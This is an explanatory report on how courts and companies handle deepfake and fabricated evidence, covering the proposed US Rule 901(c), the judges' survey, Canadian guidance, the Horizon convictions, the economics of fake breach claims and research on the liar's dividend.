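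The proposed change to Rule 104(a) would add one sentence requiring the proponent to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, "unless otherwise provided in these rules". The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987, so the sentence would mainly put existing law into the rule's text. Rule 901(a) provides otherwise, so the low standard for authenticity would stay the same. In May the committee voted unanimously to recommend publishing this change for comment.

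### What the judges' survey measured

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted to know whether deepfakes were already causing problems, so the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges in January 2026. The committee included the results in its papers. Of the 931 judges who replied (45% of those asked), 15 had faced a deepfake challenge, and ten of those had seen only one. Their answers add up to between 24 and 28 challenges during 2024 and 2025.

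That figure may be slightly too high. The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and one of those was a dispute over a zoomed-in clip of footage already in evidence. The figure also leaves out a lot, because the question covered only video, photographs and audio, not invoices, server logs or customer tables. Some disputes end without a filing or a ruling, and judges who did not reply may have seen other cases.

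The survey is good evidence that judges rarely hear deepfake challenges, but it provides almost no evidence of how many fakes they admit. Its largest gap is the fakes that nobody challenged. Challenges could become less common as fakes improve, though false accusations against genuine recordings would add to their number.

The judges' opinions about a new rule need similar care:

| | Had faced a challenge | Had not |
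|---|---|---|
| Favored amending the rules | 5 of 15 (33%) | 487 of 889 (55%) |
| Opposed it | 10 of 15 (67%) | 402 of 889 (45%) |

Fifteen judges are too small a group to establish that judges who have dealt with the problem find the present rules adequate. If such judges favored an amendment at the same 55% rate, a random group of 15 would contain five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time.

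The first step of draft Rule 901(c) would change little, since 82% of the judges new to the problem would require some initial showing anyway, though many would accept less than the draft requires. The main change would be the higher standard at the second step.

A separate survey, which the Justice Department was testing in May, may help with documents. It is for administrative law judges, who decide claims for disability and veterans' benefits, often from people without lawyers. Its questions cover a broad range of evidence and whether it matters how someone made a fake. A claimant can forge a medical report with AI or an ordinary word processor.

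### Arguments for waiting

Several committee members thought a rule would be premature. One pointed out that courts have long handled hard-to-detect forgeries, and that presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. In *Amyda*, Iowa courts rejected an unsupported deepfake claim without any special rule, which supports the view that a new rule is premature.

Shapiro added that a new rule could encourage parties to allege deepfakes, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The technology might also have changed considerably by the time a rule took effect.

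In an essay that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes, the law professor Ed Cheng argues more broadly against a rule. If anyone can fake a video, he says, jurors will learn to trust videos less, and a recording will carry only as much weight as the witness who vouches for it. Jurors also trust eyewitnesses too much, but courts generally rely on cross-examination and experts to correct this rather than on special rules of evidence.

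Capra replied that fakes would deceive jurors during an adjustment period that could be long, and that lower trust would count against genuine videos as much as fake ones. The second reply is stronger. If a doorbell camera records a theft that nobody saw, its owner could lose the benefit of real footage under Cheng's approach because other people have made fakes.

### Arguments for acting, and Delfino's proposal

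The main argument for acting now is that rulemaking is slow. According to Furman, if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. Many states model their rules on the federal ones, so a delay affects their courts too. Furman thought deepfakes might appear first in state courts, for example in family cases. The committee's federal public defender wanted to publish the draft and argued that the problem was coming to the federal courts.

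Capra's argument is based on the standard of proof. Under the present rule, once a witness recognizes the people in a video, the judge must leave the question of its authenticity to the jury, even if the opponent has real evidence that it is fake.

Delfino had earlier proposed going further by having judges decide authenticity instead of juries, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. She argued that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and she said the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". Draft Rule 901(c) adopts part of her plan, since a judge would decide first, but only after a supported challenge, and the jury could still reject the item.

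There is little evidence that judges would detect fakes better than jurors. Capra expects them to improve because they see more cases, but most of the judges who had faced a deepfake challenge had faced only one, and the judge in *Mendones* lacked the means to test every suspect exhibit. Delfino's proposal would also give judges great power over some lawsuits. If the judge in the warehouse case rejected the texts, the worker might have no evidence left to show a jury.

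### Who would pay

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and their defense lawyers, has asked the committee to consider whether the two AI rules are necessary and how they could be made workable for litigants and companies (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*).

Rule 901(c) could help or hurt companies. A clear first step might have spared the casino's owner in *DeMissie* the expense of a forensic report. But a company that relies on thousands of its own recordings and records could face more hearings if a sworn denial were enough to start one.

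If the worker's texts are genuine and the supervisor produces some evidence of AI fabrication, she may need a forensic examination of both phones to get the texts admitted. Today she could put her own testimony before the jury without one. The rule would keep out some fakes, but also some genuine items whose owners can't afford to prove them. The draft doesn't specify who should pay for the examination.

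### The October 2026 meeting

In May the committee decided not to publish Rule 901(c) but did not abandon it. It planned to question AI specialists and trial lawyers in the autumn and to keep a finished draft ready in case the courts needed one. The committee met in Boston on 15 October, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

Momentum seems to be against a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee always meant to hold the draft in reserve, so shelving it would not rule out adopting it later, but litigants should expect to work under the present rules for several years.

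The committee that oversees all the federal rules must approve any publication, and it next meets on 5 January 2027. On the timetable Furman described, a draft published in the summer of 2027 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

### Guidance in Canada and duties in US states

The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, has issued new guidance instead of a new rule. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Lee (2026) explains that the guidance does not bind courts or change the law. It tells judges how to apply existing principles, such as chain of custody and cross-examination, to the risk that a fake will pass as genuine and the risk that someone will dismiss a genuine item as fake.

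The council's advice on challenges resembles the first step of the US draft. The council advises judges to weigh a claim of fabrication against the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it merely because the technology exists or dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

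Guidance is much quicker to issue and revise than a federal rule, and it doesn't require a definition of AI that will bind courts for years. However, it has no equivalent of the draft's second step, so a judge who finds a challenge well supported still has to apply the ordinary standard for admission.

Some US states are approaching the problem through lawyers' duties. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. A lawyer who receives photographs from a client should therefore ask where they came from. This check takes little effort, but it would not have stopped the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who had no lawyer. An article in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers mentions further efforts in New York, California and Texas.

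State judges also have a short checklist from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. It covers where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what corroborates it. A judge can ask these questions without deciding whether AI was involved, so the checklist is useful for a forged spreadsheet as well as a video.

### England's computer presumption and the Horizon convictions

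A change in the law of England and Wales made computer records too hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts then presumed, under common law, that a machine was in order unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the people who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offenses such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to the system. The Post Office prosecuted most of them.

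In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

The presumption was only one of the causes. The Court of Appeal also found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the system's problems. This failure and the presumption made each other worse, because a branch manager had to point to a fault in the system while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that would have revealed one.

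Draft Rule 901(c) would not have helped the people convicted on Horizon's false figures, because nobody had fabricated those figures. The rule's first step still carries a similar danger, because the opponent must produce evidence that the proponent may hold. The accounting firm's contractor could meet such a requirement only because an outside cloud provider had kept its own record.

Under the note to draft Rule 707, judges are to consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how an AI system works. Draft Rule 901(c) has no comparable provision, so a judge who applies it should make the proponent hand over the original file, the device and the relevant logs before ruling that a challenge lacks support.

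## How cheap fabrication shifts the burden of disproof

A court can decide in advance who has to prove what, but nobody decides this for an extortion email. Even in court, the practical burden depends on how much it costs to fabricate an item of evidence and how much it costs to test one. Two calculations with invented numbers show what happens when fabrication gets cheaper and testing doesn't.

### What a convincing sample is worth

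Suppose a company puts the odds that a new breach claim is true at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The sender then supplies a convincing sample. If everyone with real data can supply one but only 2% of bluffers can, the sample has a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds become 50 to 4, a probability of about 93%.

Now suppose better tools let half of all bluffers produce an equally convincing sample. The ratio drops to 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability is only 33%.

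Cheap tools may also attract more bluffers, which lowers the odds before anyone opens the sample. If fabricated claims became ten times as common and real thefts did not, the starting odds would be 1 to 40:

| What the sender supplies | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting at 1 to 4 | Probability, starting at 1 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing sample, when few bluffers can make one | 50 | 93% | 56% |
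| A convincing sample, when half of bluffers can | 2 | 33% | 5% |
| Correct private details from records the company picks | 1,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

Private details keep their value, and the ratio of 1,000 allows for a small chance that the bluffer found them in an older leak.

Only someone with access to the company's records can use the last row. As appearance becomes less informative, journalists and customers depend more on the company's word, which makes it easier for a dishonest company to dismiss a real leak. An honest researcher whose only evidence of a leak is a plausible spreadsheet is also easier to ignore.

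### What a false claim costs each side

An extortionist who demands $5,000 and spends $50 on each claim breaks even if one target in 100 pays. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Suppose each target spends $10,000 on its investigation:

| | $50 per claim | 50 cents per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the extortionist can send for $5,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of targets that must pay | 1% | 0.01% |
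| What the targets spend on investigations | $1 million | $100 million |

The extortionist spends the same amount in both columns, but the targets' bill is a hundred times larger in the second.

The table leaves out some limits on real campaigns. Somebody still has to answer the targets and collect the money, and companies that receive a bluff every week will probably stop paying. But even if the share that paid fell from 1% to 0.1%, the 50-cent campaign would still bring in ten times its cost.

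A company that paid $5,000 to avoid a $10,000 investigation would still have to investigate, because it wouldn't know whether anyone had taken its data.

### The liar's dividend

Cheap fabrication also helps people who fabricate nothing. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes two ways a guilty person could use the technology to escape blame. One is to make a fake that contradicts the accusation. This is risky because an expert may expose it, but less so if the accuser can't afford an expert. The other is to call a genuine recording a deepfake. Chesney and Citron call the benefit of this tactic the liar's dividend, and argue that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people can then doubt real recordings too.

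People whom others already doubt would lose most from a drop in the likelihood ratio. Suppose jurors in the warehouse case think the worker's story is as likely true as false before they see her screenshots. With a ratio of 50, the screenshots raise the probability to 98%. With a ratio of 2, they raise it to 67%, and she still wins under the "more likely than not" standard. But if the jurors start at odds of 1 to 3, perhaps because she has a criminal record or the supervisor makes a better impression, the same screenshots raise the probability to 94% with a ratio of 50 and only 40% with a ratio of 2, so she loses in the second case.

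Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether false claims of fakery work. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. They then saw a response written by the researchers. In some versions, the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents.

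The table gives the change in support for the politician in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 small and 0.2 medium:

| What the researchers compared | Form of the story | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it fake, against saying nothing | Text | +0.17 to +0.21 |
| Calling it fake, against saying nothing | Video | No clear change in three of four tests, +0.14 in the other |
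| Calling it fake, against apologizing | Text | +0.10 |
| Calling it fake, against a plain denial | Text | +0.06, which could be chance |

The last row matters most for the claim that AI has created a new problem. If calling a story fake works no better than saying "I didn't do it", liars have gained little from deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also have become more effective because people now distrust what they read, but their experiment could not test this.

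It is also unclear how much the claims changed what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed the politician had said the words, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of fakery. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no consistent effect.

The weak results for video may be out of date. The one clear effect came in November 2022, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. But an election had just taken place, and that might explain the effect rather than greater awareness of deepfakes.

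Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a much larger effect for video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

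This comparison probably overstates the dividend. A politician who apologizes admits to the drunkenness, and the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing or simply denied it. Only about a sixth of the difference in ratings was linked to participants' greater belief that the clip was manipulated. Most of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were students, who may know more about deepfakes than most people.

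### From survey participants to jurors

Neither experiment shows how jurors would behave, because jurors hear both sides, listen to cross-examination and discuss the evidence with one another. Participants in some newer studies judged guilt, which is closer to what jurors do, but those studies tested fake videos rather than false claims that real evidence was fake.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that most participants relied on a deepfake's content even after an explicit warning that it was fake. This was true even of people who said they believed the warning. In its first experiment, 75 people saw a deepfake after such a warning, and their average judgment of a man's guilt was close to "maybe yes". For 100 people who saw an unrelated control video, the average was near "impossible to say". The researchers could not rule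 out that the task's framing caused the difference, because people who watch a video and then have to answer a question about guilt may assume they are supposed to use it.

A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, added a voiceover that either supported or undermined the supposed witness in the video. Undermining the witness did not make the warning more effective. This is somewhat worrying because lawyers often attack a witness's credibility, though a voiceover is much weaker than a skilled cross-examination.

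According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, researchers on the TRUE project showed mock jurors a fictional criminal trial in September 2023. The trial included a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, and the researchers then analyzed the jurors' deliberations. The article also reports that the researchers had not yet seen anyone use the liar's dividend in proceedings over mass atrocities.

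None of the experiments measured how much an unsupported claim of fakery lowers a jury's trust in a genuine exhibit. They do suggest that believing fakes and doubting genuine items can occur together.

This makes it hard to know what to tell jurors. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a report by 20 experts who want special training to help judges and jurors assess AI-made and AI-enhanced footage. According to Thomson Reuters, Judge Erica Yew of California worries that overdone warnings would make jurors skeptical of everything. Training would be safer if it taught people which records to ask for, instead of reminding them that anything could be fake.

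The warning experiments suggest that even a correct disproof may not fully undo the damage a fake does to a company. A customer who is told that a recording of the chief executive admitting to a breach was fake may still trust the company a little less.

### Four ways to place the burden

No single rule suits every dispute. One dispute might involve a large company that receives an anonymous extortion email. Another might be the warehouse worker's case, changed so that the supervisor sent his threats through the employer's messaging system and the employer therefore controls the logs.

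| Who has to prove the point | Anonymous extortionist against a large company | Worker against the employer that holds the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser | Stops cheap bluffs, but may delay help for real victims | A true claim can fail for lack of records |
| The party with the records | Anyone can force the company to attempt an impossible proof | Works well if the logs survive and are honest |
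| Whoever can check most cheaply | Works for the sample, but not for "nobody got in" | Works if each side checks what it holds |
| Both, in stages | Limits full investigations to claims with specific support | Works if the first stage asks only for what she has |

Requiring the accuser to prove the claim is a sensible default for the public and the press, since an unsupported claim deserves little belief. But an anonymous extortionist loses almost nothing by failing to prove it. Chesney and Citron noted that victims often can't identify a person who uses anonymity software or reach one who is abroad, and that lawsuits are expensive in any case. If the theft is real, the company's customers bear the risk while the company waits for proof.

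The worker, by contrast, has given her name and testifies under oath, and a court can punish her for lying. She risks far more than 50 cents by making a false claim, so there is less need to discourage her. If she had to prove everything without the employer's logs, the employer could win by doing nothing.

Placing the burden on the party with the records suits the worker's case. The employer can search its message archive in an afternoon, and the risk of losing for lack of records gives it a reason to keep them. The rule is unfair if the employer deleted the messages on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a dispute. It also relies on the employer's honesty, since whoever controls the logs may be able to alter them.

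The same rule is unworkable against an extortionist because it would require the company to prove that nobody had ever entered its systems or its suppliers', and anyone could trigger that duty with one email. The US health-privacy presumption avoids this problem because an email alone doesn't trigger it.

The burden of checking a claim can fall on whoever can do it most easily, which works better when the parties divide the dispute into smaller questions. The company can look up the sample's rows in its own database. An extortionist who has the other records can answer questions about five of them in minutes. A supplier can search its own export logs. The worker can provide her phone while the employer searches its archive.

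Assigning each check to whoever can do it most easily creates two problems. That person often wants a particular answer, so someone else may have to repeat the check. Efficient checkers would also receive more of the work, and 10,000 checks take a lot of effort even if each one takes little.

The burden falls on both sides in stages. The accuser first provides something specific, and the other side then has to respond with its records. Suppose companies in an industry receive 1,000 breach claims, of which 20 are true. Investigating all of them at $10,000 each would cost $10 million. Instead, each company first spends $500 per claim to save its logs, run its standard searches and compare the accuser's sample with private records. If 19 of the 20 true claims and 2% of the false ones pass this check, about 39 claims need a full investigation, and the total cost is about $890,000.

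The companies save about $9.1 million but miss one real theft. In the earlier retailer example, wrongly denying a theft added $5 million to its cost, so the saving would outweigh the error on those figures. They leave out harm to customers, which is a good reason to reopen a claim when new evidence appears. The saving also depends on private records. If the companies judged claims only by appearance and half of the false ones passed, the total would be about $5.6 million.

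In court, the worker could begin with her testimony, the dates of the messages and access to the conversation on her phone. The employer would then have to produce its archive for those dates or explain why it can't. If the archive still conflicted with the conversation on her phone, a neutral examiner could compare them, with the employer paying first and the court dividing the cost later. This seems the fairest of the four arrangements, as long as the first stage doesn't require an expert she can't afford.

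Draft Rule 901(c) also works in stages. Furman's committee says the second stage needs a higher standard because anyone can now make a deepfake with little effort or expense. Brinsa reports that Daniel Capra has proposed listing eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge at the first stage, including odd metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. If the worker disputed the employer's log, she would need the employer's files to find most of the other kinds of fact.

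### The view that courts already cope

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, make the fullest case against alarm. They accept that fakes may become impossible to distinguish from genuine recordings, but compare the problem to witness testimony. People distinguish lies from true statements only about 54% of the time, yet courts can rely on witnesses because jurors also consider a witness's motives and answers under cross-examination, along with other evidence.

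English and American judges used to bar testimony from the parties to a civil case, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists, because they expected such people to lie. Legislatures began to remove those bans in the 1840s. Diamantis and colleagues see a ban on recordings that someone could have faked as an extreme version of the same mistake. Photographers could fake images by the 1860s, but courts still learned to use photographs.

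Diamantis and colleagues' main example is a car crash at an intersection. A passerby filming her dog happens to record the traffic light in the background. She doesn't know either driver, testifies that she didn't alter the video, and hands over her phone. AI could have made the same footage, but she has no reason to fake it and lie under oath. If jurors become more skeptical of recordings in general, they say, that is "the system working as intended".

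Jurors should give less weight to an item that is easier to fake. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move them less than evidence with a ratio of 50. But jurors can discount evidence correctly and still leave an honest person without a remedy. A driver with a neutral witness is hurt little by this discount, but it can defeat the claim of a warehouse worker who has no such witness and whose opponent holds the records that could support her.

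Diamantis and colleagues predict that courts will respond to deepfakes by asking for more evidence, which someone has to find and pay for. They also suggest that if courts exclude recordings automatically, they should do so only when the witness has a plausible motive to lie. That condition would cover almost every party to a lawsuit, including the worker.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion from current practice. In a talk summarized in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), she said she knew of no case in which a lawyer had knowingly tried to submit a deepfake as evidence, which would put the lawyer's license at risk. She thinks judges can adapt the present rules, for example by letting a witness vouch for a video only if the witness was at the scene. She also said people had begun to use the deepfake defense, but courts had rejected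 it when nothing supported it.

The small number of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey of federal judges couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* describes the visible flaws that gave away the video in *Mendones*, but a current generator could avoid them. Brinsa reports that a Virginia state judge called family cases a hotbed of fabricated images, and the federal survey didn't cover those courts. Lawyers' duties also don't restrain people who represent themselves or clients who deceive their lawyers.

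Pfefferkorn shares the worry that jurors will be less likely to believe people who can't afford equipment that signs photographs. Her example was a $9,000 camera, but some ordinary phones could already sign photos by then, so the gap in access is narrower than that price suggests.

The argument from legal history is weakest for extortion, because it depends on safeguards that only a court provides. A judge can order a party to hand over a phone, a lawyer can question a witness, and a liar can go to prison. The hotel that receives an anonymous email has none of these safeguards before the deadline. It can compare the sample with its own records and ask its suppliers to do the same, but it pays for that work whether or not the sender has any real data.
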